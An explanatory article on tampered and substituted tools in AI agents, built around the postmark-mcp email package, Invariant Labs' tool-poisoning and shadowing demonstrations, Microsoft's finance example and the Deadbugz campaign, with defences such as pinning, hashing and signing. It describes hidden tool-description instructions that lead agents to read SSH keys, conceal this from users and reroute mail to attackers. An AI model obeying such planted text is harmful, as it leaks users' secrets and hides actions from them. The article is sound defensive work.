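# Function compromise in agentic AI: tampered and substituted tools

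## What function compromise is and where a tool can be altered

Function compromise is a security failure in which an attacker alters or replaces a tool that an AI agent can call, so that the agent's ordinary work serves the attacker. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it choose and carry out actions towards a goal. A tool, or function, is software that the agent can call, for example to send an email or read a file. The fault lies in the software that connects the model to the outside world, so the model may be sound and the user's request harmless.

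The term "function compromise" appears in a taxonomy of agent failures by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. Microsoft released the taxonomy in April 2025 and revised it in June 2026. By then, many agents were getting their tools from third parties.

### One tool call, step by step

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Developers now download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An MCP server offers tools. An MCP client, which sits inside the agent's application, fetches the tools' descriptions and sends the calls. The current specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), illustrates the exchange with a weather tool:

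1. The client asks the server which tools it has. The server replies with a list. The entry for the weather tool holds its name, a one-line description of what it does, and a definition of the input it needs, which is a city name or zip code.
2. The client puts these entries in front of the model along with the user's request. The model picks the weather tool and writes a call, which consists of the tool's name and the input "New York".
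3. The client passes the call to the server, and the tool's code runs.
4. The server returns a result (72°F, partly cloudy). The client hands it to the model, which reads it and decides what to do next.

The model reads a tool's description and result but normally not its code, and nothing in this exchange proves that the code matches the description. The protocol has also had no sessions since July 2026. According to the release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026), each request is independent and can reach any running copy of the server. The machine that runs the code may therefore not be the one that supplied the description.

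The code runs with whatever permissions the user or the application has given it, which are often broad. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) points out that a package that installs a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server on the user's machine gains access to file paths, to API keys (the passwords that programs use with one another) and to the settings where programs store such secrets. The overview of the MCP specification describes tools as "arbitrary code execution" and requires applications to get the user's consent before any call, but the protocol itself cannot enforce this.

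### Microsoft's entry of April 2025

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the white paper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues that sets out the first version of Microsoft's taxonomy, uses two names for this failure. It is "Function compromise and malicious functions" in the overview table and "Tool compromise" in the detailed entry. The first name is broader because it also covers functions that were malicious from the start.

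In the detailed entry, an attacker "compromises a tool or function available to an agent." The function may then either do something malicious when the agent calls it or return a response that gives the agent new instructions. The white paper lists this among ten "existing" security failures, which also occur in AI systems that are not agents, as opposed to "novel" failures, which only agents have. The only reason it gives for greater concern in agents is that a compromised tool can do more damage the more an agent does on its own.

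In the sample scenario, an agent uses a plugin, an add-on tool that sends documents to an outside service. An attacker gains access to the plugin's code and changes the web address it sends them to. After that, any documents the agent sends through the plugin go to the attacker.

In terms of the weather example, almost everything about this call is normal. The plugin appears in the list under its usual name and description. The model correctly chooses it because the user wants a document sent, and writes a correct call. The problem arises only when the code runs and sends the document to the wrong place. The attacker controls what the plugin returns, so they can send back the usual confirmation, and could even forward the document to its proper destination so that nobody misses it. The agent may therefore see nothing unusual.

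A careful user might not notice the tampering either. The Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to show users the inputs of a call before sending it, to guard against data leaks, but here the inputs are correct and the false address is in the plugin's code. A more capable model would have had no more information than a weak one. Someone monitoring the plugin's network connections would have a better chance of noticing.

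Bryan and colleagues call this kind of effect "agent action abuse", in which the agent still pursues its original purpose but also pursues the attacker's. Their scenario is hypothetical. The team based the taxonomy on tests of Microsoft's own agents, discussions with other groups in the company and interviews with outside developers. Microsoft has since described that first version as largely forward-looking.

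### Code, description and result

An attacker can tamper with a tool in three places: the code that runs, the description the model reads beforehand, and the result it reads afterwards. The April 2025 entry deals with the code and the result but does not mention the description, although the model learns from it what the tool is for.

**Code.** Altered code needs no cooperation from the model, and a long line of people can reach it. The tool's author can change it in an update, as happened with the email package postmark-mcp in 2025, and so can anyone who takes over the author's account. Another way in is the package registry, the public store from which developers download software. In one scenario in OWASP's *Software Supply Chain Attacks & Dependency Tampering* (2025), attackers compromise a registry and replace particular versions of a library that agents use. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide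 Application Security Project, is a community that publishes free security guidance.)

Attackers can also target a dependency, which is third-party software the tool relies on. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate threat because the server's behaviour changes while its own code stays the same. A reviewer who read only that code would find nothing wrong. When a tool runs on someone else's server, the host can change it without touching the user's machine. Some changes don't require access to code. If the address in Microsoft's scenario had been in a configuration file, permission to edit that file would have been enough.

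An attacker can steer an agent by putting malicious text in a tool's description, because the model treats the description as trusted context (*Securing the AI Agent*, 2026). This attack is called tool poisoning, and the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated it in April 2025. The client cannot simply withhold the description, because the model needs it to choose a tool.

The server's author and its host can both rewrite the tool's description, even after the tool is in use. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and the client then fetches the new list. This lets developers add features, but it also permits a rug pull, in which a tool becomes malicious after users have trusted or approved it.

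An attacker who cannot reach the original tool may be able to substitute another. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* covers an impostor server that copies the name, description and tools of a trusted one. MCP's naming rules offer limited protection. Tool names should be unique within one server, but two servers may each offer a tool called "search". Under the specification, clients should not rely on the name a server gives itself to tell the tools apart.

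**Result.** Whoever controls a tool's code also controls what it returns, so a compromised tool can do its job properly and add instructions to its answer. The specification advises clients to validate results before passing them to the model. This is easy for a temperature, which should be a number, but much harder for an email or a web page, where any sentence is valid. People who have never touched the tool can also insert instructions into its results by writing something that it later fetches. This case is on the border between function compromise and a different failure.

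### What the June 2026 version changed

Version 2.0 of the taxonomy adds seven categories and draws on twelve months of tests against deployed agents. Microsoft's announcement, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, explains that the taxonomy's earlier coverage of function compromise "predated standardization around MCP and plugin protocols". In April 2025, MCP was about five months old and had yet to become the usual way of connecting models to tools.

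Two of the new categories concern tools. One, "MCP / Plugin Abuse", covers attacks specific to those protocols. It includes the poisoning of tool descriptions, which the old entry left out, as well as instructions injected from the server's side and malicious servers that override the behaviour of trusted ones. In the last case, the attacker changes how the agent uses the victim's trusted tools without altering the tools themselves.

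"Agentic Supply Chain Compromise" covers the components that agents get from others, such as plugin registries, MCP servers and prompt templates. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they get from someone else, and it usually delivers malicious code. Microsoft argues that in this case the component delivers plain-language instructions, which alter the agent's behaviour "without touching any binary". The team classes this as novel, reasoning that such an attack was not possible until agents began to read tool definitions from third-party registries.

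The argument holds for text, because an agent, unlike a conventional program, can change its behaviour when someone rewrites its manual. It applies less well to the changed-address plugin. That attack delivers code, so it fits the old notion of a supply-chain attack better than the new category, and the examples under "MCP / Plugin Abuse" do not obviously include it. It still fits best under the 2025 entry, but the announcement presents the seven categories as additions and does not specify whether that entry remains beside them. The recommended defences cover both kinds of alteration, since they include checking the signatures and origin of plugins before installation and scanning descriptions for hidden instructions.

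Microsoft's testers got around human approval at "very high frequency" and observed indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning at high frequency, but the announcement gives no frequency rating for tool compromise or for either of the new tool categories. According to the announcement, 99 entries for MCP-related software appeared in 2025 in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Those entries record weaknesses in software, so they don't measure how many tools someone has tampered with.

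### Borders with other failures

Several other failures can cause the same harm as the changed-address plugin. In Microsoft's scenario for indirect prompt injection, which the company calls XPIA, an attacker plants a document containing an instruction to send all documents to an outside address. The agent retrieves the document and follows the instruction. The tool that fetched the document had not been altered and worked correctly. Replacing it would not help, because the planted document would still be there.

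Memory poisoning also leaves the tools intact and working as designed. Bryan and colleagues tested it on an email assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A single email contained a request to forward future messages about the company's code to an outsider, and the assistant saved the request to its memory. The attack worked in 40% of trials, and in more than 80% once the researchers had told the assistant to check its memory before replying.

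An agent can also misuse an unaltered tool with no attacker involved. In the white paper's example of "excessive agency", a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent uses its access to the personnel system to dismiss the employee.

OWASP makes similar distinctions in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026), which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises. The pairing below is approximate.

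| What the attacker alters | Microsoft's 2025 entry | Nearest OWASP category |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Tool compromise | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) |
| Material that an honest tool fetches | Cross domain prompt injection (XPIA) | Agent goal hijack (ASI01) |
| The agent's stored memory | Memory poisoning | Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) |
| Nothing: the agent misuses a sound tool | Excessive agency | Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) |

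The two lists are not independent, since members of Microsoft's red team helped review OWASP's. They also don't match exactly. OWASP's supply-chain category concerns third-party components, so a tool that a company wrote itself and an insider then altered fits it poorly. OWASP's tool misuse category includes manipulated tool outputs, which overlaps with Microsoft's second route.

Function compromise is hardest to distinguish from other attacks when it works through the tool's output. A compromised tool that returns instructions and an uncompromised tool that fetches a planted web page can give the model identical text, so the model cannot tell them apart. The difference matters to whoever has to repair the system. As a practical test, the case is function compromise if a clean copy of the tool would stop the attack.

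A real incident may not fit a single category, because one failure often leads to another. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), which sorts agent failures into nine classes, gives the example of a compromised component that enables indirect prompt injection, giving the attacker access beyond what the agent was meant to have. A poisoned tool description can likewise cause an agent to misuse a sound tool from another server. If a compromised tool has already written instructions into the agent's memory, an attack that began as function compromise continues as memory poisoning even after the tool is replaced with a clean copy.

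## Altered tool code: the postmark-mcp package and malicious skills

In September 2025, an attacker altered postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. The package let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. From version 1.0.16, it also sent hidden copies of emails to an outsider. Five months earlier, Microsoft's taxonomy had described a similar hypothetical attack on a document plugin.

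### Ten days on npm

Postmark wrote an MCP server and published the code on GitHub but not on npm. Someone else copied the code and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark has since said that it had no involvement with the package and that its own service remained secure.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates version 1.0.0 of the impostor package to 15 September. Version 1.0.16 came out on 17 September, according to The Hacker News (2025), and 1.0.18, the latest version that Snyk noted, appeared the same day. The security company Koi asked the publisher for an explanation after its scanning software flagged 1.0.16. The publisher deleted the package without replying, and it was gone from npm by 25 September, when Koi's report appeared. OSV, a public database of flawed and malicious open-source packages, added an entry, *Malicious code in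 postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025), on 26 September. Koi, Postmark and OSV all give 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

The tool therefore worked properly for about two days and was available in its altered form for about eight. Some accounts conflict with this timeline. Koi writes of an assistant copying emails to an outsider "for months", which may be a general warning but cannot be true of this package. Bishop Fox's *Otto-Support* dates the discovery to 29 September, three days after the OSV entry. Postmark says the attacker built trust over 15 versions, but all of them came out within two days. Users probably relied more on a familiar name and a mature-looking version number than on a track record.

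The publisher's identity is less certain. Koi describes the publisher as a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. The package's files name a different person, Jabal Torres. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* explains that Torres works at Postmark and created the original server, so the name was probably copied with the code. None of these sources establishes whether the engineer in Paris made the change or someone else was using the engineer's account.

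### Downloads and victims

npm recorded a total of 1,643 downloads of the package, according to The Hacker News. Koi estimated the number of victims from 1,500 downloads a week. It assumed that 20% of these were in active use and that each represented one organisation, which gives 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the attacker would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day.

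Koi presents this as a guess, and it is probably too high. The 1,643 downloads cover the package's whole history, including the two days when it was harmless. One developer may download a package several times, and automated systems download packages too. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a scan of version 1.0.18, lists no other package that depended on it. Neither Koi nor Postmark has named a victim.

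Snyk published the code of version 1.0.18, in which the hidden copy appears in the tool for ordinary emails but not in the separate tool for emails built from a template. Emails that agents sent from templates would therefore not have been copied, contrary to the claim that the tool copied every email. Deleting the package from npm did not remove installed copies, which kept leaking emails until users uninstalled them.

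### Why the model could not notice

The model received the email tool's name and a short description of each input, such as the recipient, subject and body. There was no input for a blind copy. The model wrote a correct call, and the tool's code then added the hidden recipient. The tool returned an accurate confirmation that it had sent the email, with a message number, the recipient and the subject.

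The assistant never received a request to copy everything to a strange address, although Koi writes at one point as if it had obeyed one. As with Microsoft's document plugin, checking each call by hand would have revealed nothing, and recipients could not see the blind copy either. The version number didn't help, because the code in Snyk's article reports version 1.0.0 to clients, although the package was by then at 1.0.18.

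### A hidden copy inside a permitted request

A common defence against data theft is to let a program contact only the network destinations on a permitted list. This would stop the changed-address plugin in Microsoft's scenario, because the documents go to a server not on the list. The vendor Zealynx claims it would have stopped postmark-mcp too.

The published code contradicts this. The tool added the attacker's address to the message's blind-copy field and passed the message to Postmark's own software, which sent it to Postmark in a single request with the user's credentials. Postmark's servers then delivered both copies. As another vendor, MintMCP, correctly notes, the theft needed no network calls beyond the normal send. Any list that let the tool send email would also have let the copies through. For the same reason, Snyk's advice to block the attacker's domain on the user's network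 would not have stopped them.

A defender could have caught the copy only by comparing the recipients in the request with those in the model's call. Afterward, the best place to look was the record of sent mail, and both Koi and Snyk told users to search their email logs for the attacker's domain.

### Pinning and its limits

Developers can guard against malicious updates by pinning software, which means fixing it to one exact version so that it cannot change unnoticed. Bishop Fox notes that people who had pinned an earlier version were unaffected, while those who accepted updates, the default in most package managers, got the altered code. But anyone who first installed and pinned the package after 17 September would have pinned the malicious version. Some developers also hold back new releases for a few days in case someone finds a problem, but in this case even a week would have been slightly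 too short.

A version number also doesn't guarantee that the files in a release stay the same. *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* (Schütze, 2026) points out that PyPI, the public registry for Python software, lets publishers add files to a release for up to 14 days after it comes out. The remedy is to record a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each file, so that the installer refuses any file that does not match. The pins also have to cover every package the tool depends on, directly or indirectly.

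Many MCP servers fail on this last point. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports findings by James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight, who studied servers on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. One server's configuration named a single exact release. Over five weeks, with that configuration unchanged, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit.

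The cause was the launcher, uvx, which downloads and runs Python packages. The project included a lock file listing exact versions and hashes for everything the server needs, but uvx ignored it and used a looser list of requirements. Whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched the then-current versions of about 60 packages. Most launches reused a stored copy, but uvx still built a new one about every two days. The servers on this workstation also had access to the company's firewall and other management systems, so a malicious dependency would have had that access too.

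Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at every install or image build. The sample was not random, and Corelight measured exposure rather than attacks. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes an actual attack, in which malware reached a developer's machine through an unpinned dependency that uvx had downloaded for an MCP server.

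Corelight tested a complete freeze on five servers. The team pinned each one to an exact code revision, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched it directly and turned off update checks. The servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and the installed packages matched the original list each time.

Freezing leaves users with older code. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. Somebody therefore has to keep checking for known flaws. Lagermann told Zorz that the servers he maintains get a nightly review and, if it finds a flaw, an update the next morning. Freezing also protects only software on the user's own machine, not tools that run on someone else's server.

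Freezing a package's version also doesn't help if it is the wrong package. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) points out that using Postmark's own code from GitHub would have avoided this attack. Postmark now publishes an official npm package under its parent company's name, with only three dependencies, all pinned to exact versions. But an official name does not guarantee that a package is safe. In November 2025, OSV (2025) listed as malicious three versions of the company Postman's own MCP server, which is unrelated to Postmark's.

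### How common malicious skills are

Nobody has a good count of altered MCP tools, but researchers have counted malicious skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. An attacker can therefore use the scripts, the instructions, or both.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills collected from two community registries in January 2026. An automated search for suspicious patterns flagged 4,287 of them. The researchers ran these in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and keys, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two reviewers examined those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. One malicious skill, called "email", blind-copied all messages to an attacker, as postmark-mcp had done.

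The paper gives 157 as a lower bound. The researchers reviewed a tenth of the candidates that the test had not confirmed and judged 1.9% of them to be missed attacks. If that rate holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, the total would rise by about 80 skills. Another 93.2% of the reviewed skills contained triggers that had not fired within the 60-second test, so it is unclear what those skills would do in longer use.

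In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries. Their software flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious, or 0.27% of those scanned. The registries had not yet confirmed these findings when the paper appeared. The rate is higher than in the earlier scan, but this does not show that the problem grew, because the two teams used different registries and methods.

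Rates also vary widely between marketplaces. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Snyk found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on the ClawHub marketplace, or close to 2%. Much higher figures, such as the 26% sometimes cited, count skills with any risky pattern, including honest mistakes. All these figures describe the skills on offer, not how many people installed a malicious one. A few publishers can also change the figures greatly. A single actor was behind 54.1% of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious.

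A one-time scan also misses skills that are harmless when scanned but become malicious later. In August 2026, the security company Zenity reported cloned skills that had changed in this way, as the postmark-mcp package had.

### Familiar methods and new ones

Koi called postmark-mcp the world's first sighting of a malicious MCP server. Semgrep replied that the attack was "in many ways, not a first", because the attacker had used known methods against a new kind of package. Both can be right. The attacker copied a trusted package, released clean versions and then added a harmful line, which would have worked just as well with an email library that no AI used.

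Microsoft claims more novelty for attacks that reach an agent through its supply chain as plain-language instructions. The best evidence against this claim comes from Guo and colleagues, who gathered 703 malicious skills that attackers had published. Of these, 86.3% name a trustworthy-looking program as a prerequisite, and that program is malware. The researchers found almost no prompt injection. Other skills reused old code. One, "math-calculator", gives an attacker remote control of the machine through code that works identically to that of an earlier malicious Python package, with only the attacker's address changed.

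The 86.3% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Two accounts published 81% of the samples, so the figure mostly reflects their habits. It also depends on how one classifies a fake prerequisite, because the malware is ordinary but the agent reads and follows the instruction to install it. Guo and colleagues use a skill of this kind to illustrate prompt injection, and compare it to a phishing email written for an AI instead of a person.

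Liu and colleagues found a similar mixture. Of the 632 flaws they labelled in their 157 skills, 84.2% were in the instruction file and only 8.5% in code files. But the most common flaw was downloading and running outside code, a standard supply-chain technique. About a third were attacks that manipulated the agent, hid instructions from the user, or leaked data from the agent's context.

On this evidence, Microsoft is right that text can now deliver an attack, but the payload is still mostly conventional malware. A small number of the 703 skills go further and attack the agent itself, for example by changing its identity or how it prioritizes its instructions.

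In tests by Guo and colleagues, the strongest scanner built for skills caught 98.4% of those with malicious code, but did far worse on those that relied on instructions. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, ranked first when scored only on skills found in the wild, but near the bottom on the full range of attacks.

### Where ordinary malware ends

A malicious MCP server does not have to involve the agent's work. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, December 2026), which covers research by the security company Apiiro, describes two servers disguised as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. The attackers had manipulated GitHub's search results so that one of their projects came first in 18 of 54 searches a developer might run. A user has to copy a server from GitHub and connect an agent such as Claude or Cursor to it.

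As soon as the agent starts the server, a hidden task downloads Windows malware. One part monitors the clipboard and replaces any cryptocurrency address the user copies with one of the attackers' addresses. The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900, although Apiiro does not equate this sum with victims' losses. In Apiiro's test, the malware was running before the agent had called any tool, so asking the user to approve the first call would have been too late.

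These servers are fake tools, but the attack is best described as ordinary malware. The agent only starts a program, and the result would be the same if the user had started it by hand. With postmark-mcp, nothing leaked until the agent sent an email, and each theft happened during a task that the user had asked for. The postmark-mcp attack is function compromise because it depended on the agent's own calls. By the same reasoning, the poisoned dependency that FutureSearch describes was ordinary malware, even though it arrived through a tool.

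The two kinds also call for different precautions. Checks on individual calls cannot stop code that runs at startup, so protection has to come from vetting the server before it runs or from running it in an isolated environment without access to the user's files. Isolation would have done little against postmark-mcp, which needed only the email access its users had meant to give it.

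## Altered tool descriptions: from the first demonstration to the Deadbugz campaign

In *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs described an attack that needed no harmful code, only a malicious tool description. The tool adds two numbers and returns the correct sum.

### The addition tool

The tool took two numbers and a piece of text called a side note. Its description contained a hidden instruction for the model to read two files on the user's computer before adding the numbers, and to pass the files' contents as the side note. One file held settings for the coding assistant Cursor, which often include credentials for other MCP servers. The other was a private SSH key, which gives access to remote computers. The description also included instructions to explain the mathematics of addition at length and not to mention the files.

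When Invariant tried this on Cursor, the agent read both files and sent their contents to the server along with the numbers. Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the two researchers behind the disclosure, writes that "no code was injected or executed". The model followed the text, and the client passed on the resulting tool call.

Cursor's users could see that the tool existed but could not read its description. Cursor asked them to confirm the call, but the dialog showed only a short summary, and even the expanded view left out the key. The reply that followed was mostly about arithmetic.

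The stolen key was in the call itself, unlike the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp, so a dialog that showed every input would have exposed it. Showing every input would not always be enough, because, as Invariant points out, an attacker can have the model encode the data first.

A malicious server on the user's own machine could often read such files itself, so a poisoned description helps the attacker less there. It helps more with a remote server, which cannot open the user's files but can get the agent to open them.

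A malicious tool can do harm without being called. A client loads tool descriptions when it connects to a server, whereas MCP's consent rule applies to calls. *Jumping the line*, by Trail of Bits, another security company, gives the example of a description that falsely claims the user's operating system needs an extra prefix on every command. The prefix lets anyone on the machine read and write to the user's home folder. The clients that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, added it when they used other tools. The company doubts that human approval would help much, because people often consult an assistant about things they don't know well and may not recognise a bad command.

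### Tool shadowing

In its second experiment, Invariant connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted server supplied an email tool, and a malicious one supplied the addition tool with a new description. According to this description, all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons, with the real recipient named in the body. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had specified someone else. The changed recipient was visible only in the tool call's inputs, and the agent never mentioned it.

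In this technique, which Invariant calls shadowing, one server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tool. MCP is meant to keep servers apart, but Beurer-Kellner explains that most clients give the model all the descriptions in a single prompt. The malicious server therefore needs no connection to the email server.

The harm resembles what postmark-mcp caused, but the fix is different. The email tool itself has not been tampered with, so reinstalling it would not help. The user has to find and remove the addition tool, which may not appear in the call log because the agent never needed to call it.

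### The WhatsApp demonstration

A user who read either of those descriptions in full would probably have refused the tool. A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated a way around that check. The attacker's server offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day, with a harmless one-line description for the user to approve, then supplied a different description the second time it started. Some clients displayed the first description but did not notify users of the change.

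The new description contained instructions for using a trusted WhatsApp tool on another server. The agent was to send messages to a different number and include the user's recent chats. When the user next sent a message, the agent sent it to the attacker along with any chat history it had already loaded. The data left through WhatsApp, and the agent never called the fact tool. Isolating the malicious server would not have helped, because that server only supplied text.

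The user still had to confirm the message, but the dialog was misleading. It showed a bare phone number, which is hard to check for anyone who relies on a contact list, and a message that appeared to contain only "Hi". The chat history followed on the same line after a long run of spaces, visible only if the user scrolled right.

Invariant also tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message with similar instructions, which is ordinary indirect prompt injection. This leaked the user's contacts, but the researchers had to adapt the wording and found this version slightly harder. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. If so, controlling a description is more useful to an attacker than planting text for a tool to fetch, though a single pair of demonstrations is weak evidence for this.

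### Microsoft's finance example

In June 2026, Microsoft illustrated the same idea with an example set in a company's finance department. The example does not describe a particular incident. Microsoft reports that such techniques appeared against a growing range of enterprise agents in 2026, but it does not identify any affected organisation.

In the example, a finance team builds an agent to help analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent can use the company's database of approved suppliers, its Outlook email and a third-party MCP server that checks bank details. The team's service owner approves the third-party server, but nobody carries out a separate security review. The attack then has four phases:

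1. **Poisoning.** A developer updates the third-party server. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same. Among the formatting guidance in the description, there is now an instruction to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to the call, supposedly to help detect fraud.
2. **Silent renewal of trust.** The agent receives the new description. If the platform doesn't require approval for such changes, the description takes effect immediately.
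3. **Use.** An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent collects the invoices and sends the summary along with the request to check the bank details.
4. **Theft.** The server replies that the details are valid and passes the summary to the attacker. The analyst sees a normal answer, and the default settings may raise no alert.

Each step is permitted on its own. The company has approved the tool, the analyst is entitled to read the invoices, and the call goes to a server on the permitted list. Microsoft attributes the problem to the trust between the components. The database releases the invoices because the analyst may see them, and the agent sends them on because it follows the instruction in the tool's description. No step checks whether a service that verifies bank details should receive thirty unpaid invoices.

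Microsoft stresses that the attack exploits no vulnerability in Copilot, its AI assistant. That is fair about the software's code. But whoever configures the platform decides whether a new tool description needs approval, so the third party is not solely responsible for the second phase.

### The Deadbugz campaign

Two months later, someone tried to distribute a server that changed its own tool descriptions. On 10 August 2026, a single GitHub account sent 23 pull requests (proposed changes that a software project's maintainers can accept or reject) to unrelated AI and developer projects in about 74 minutes, according to Pillar Security's report *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026). Seventeen of the pull requests added a remote server to a project's MCP configuration, four pointed to a hidden script on the local machine, and two proposed entries in directories or lists.

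The server, "productivity-suite", offered two working tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. It also counted each client's tool calls, and after the third it began to return different metadata. The new text instructed the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to conceal the search. It appeared in the tool list and in the server's prompts, which are message templates that an MCP server can offer alongside its tools.

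In Microsoft's example, a developer has to publish an update. The Deadbugz server contained both versions from the start, so a quick inspection would have shown only the harmless one. Pillar made three ordinary text requests, then fetched a prompt and received the malicious instructions. The source code was public and included the trigger, so a careful reader could have found it, but users of a remote server generally cannot confirm that it runs the published code.

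How soon a new description reaches the model depends on the client. The Deadbugz server advertised that its tool list could change, which allows compatible clients to fetch it again. According to a user's bug report, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, Cursor and Claude Code ignored a server's notice of new tools until the session restarted. In such a client, the altered descriptions might not have reached the model until the next session. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol specifies that tool lists no longer vary between connections, but a malicious server can disregard that rule.

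There is no evidence that the campaign succeeded. When Pillar reviewed the 23 pull requests, 19 were closed and four were still open. None had been merged through GitHub, although a maintainer could have copied a change by hand. Pillar's report documents no victims, but it was published within two days of the pull requests, so it would not include any later ones. The report attributes the campaign to the GitHub account but doesn't establish who was behind it.

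### Fingerprints taken at approval

A client can detect a changed description by storing a cryptographic hash of the version the user approved and comparing it with the hash of what the server sends later. Invariant recommended this in its first disclosure. In July 2025, Trail of Bits released a tool that applies the same principle by keeping a record of the approved text (*We built the security layer MCP always needed*, 2025).

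The software sits between the agent's application and the MCP server. At first it blocks everything, so not even the descriptions reach the model. The user reads the server's general instructions, its tool descriptions and the descriptions of each input, then approves them. If a tool's description or inputs later change, the software blocks that tool until the user approves the new version. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server.

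This would have caught the new description in the WhatsApp demonstration and stopped Microsoft's example in its second phase. It would not have caught the original addition tool, whose description was already malicious when the user first saw it. In that case, protection depends on the first review and on the reviewer seeing the whole text. Trail of Bits' software therefore also displays the control characters that attackers can use to hide text in a terminal window.

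The comparison has to cover what the server sends as well as the software installed on the user's machine. Seventeen of the Deadbugz pull requests configured a remote server, so there was no local package to pin or check. Even a local copy of the program would still have matched its original hash after the third call, because the program changes its output, not its code.

The comparison also has to cover more than the tool list. According to its documentation, Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector* compares general instructions, tool descriptions and input definitions. The documentation does not mention prompts. The Deadbugz server changed its tool list at the same time as its prompts, so a check of the tools could still have raised an alarm, but a server that changed only its prompts could have escaped that check. MCP has separate change notices for tools and prompts, and a server can also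 alter a prompt's text without adding or removing any prompts. Prompts are harder to fingerprint because their text can legitimately vary with what the user enters.

### Who approves the changes

A fingerprint shows that a tool has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change is acceptable. Fogel wants clients to require renewed approval before an altered tool can influence sensitive actions. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP published in March, reports that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. The protocol's July revision lists neither signed definitions nor renewed approval among its changes. In November, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) still recommended that clients store fingerprints and ask a person to approve new descriptions.

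Asking users to approve changes to tool descriptions becomes less useful the more often they are asked. Trail of Bits warns that a vendor with a large service may change its tool descriptions with every update, and that users who see constant alerts may miss a malicious change or turn off the protection. For servers that change often, it recommends that an organisation's security engineers review the changes centrally.

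OpenAI takes a similar approach with apps published in ChatGPT. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the developer jbrodriguez reported that a small change to a tool description was not appearing in ChatGPT. He or she was told that ChatGPT uses a reviewed snapshot of the descriptions, so the change would have to be submitted for review as a new version.

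This would block the change of description in Microsoft's example, but it does not prevent changes to the tool's behaviour. According to another thread on the forum, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, calls still go to the developer's live server. The server could therefore change what it does with the data it receives, or put instructions in its results, while the reviewed description stayed the same.

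### Signed definitions

*ETDI* (2025) proposes that tool providers sign their definitions. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) summarise the scheme in *Systematization of Knowledge*. The provider signs the tool's description, input definition and permissions with a private key. The agent's application checks the signature with the matching public key when it loads the tool and again at each call. Any functional change requires a new signature and new authorisation from the user.

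A valid signature proves that the definition came from the key holder and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not prove good intent. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* that a correctly signed tool can do its advertised job and still leak data.

In Microsoft's example, the benefit of signing would depend on who changed the description. An intruder without the signing key could not sign the new text, but a dishonest developer with the key could. The attackers owned Invariant's test servers and the Deadbugz server, so they could have signed both the harmless and the malicious descriptions. In those cases, the scheme helps only by requiring renewed authorisation, which a client can do without signatures.

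Signatures would be more useful against impostors and tampering by a server's host. But providers would have to manage signing keys, which MCP does not currently require. Trail of Bits chose a wrapper partly because it works without changes to existing servers.

### Limits on high-impact actions

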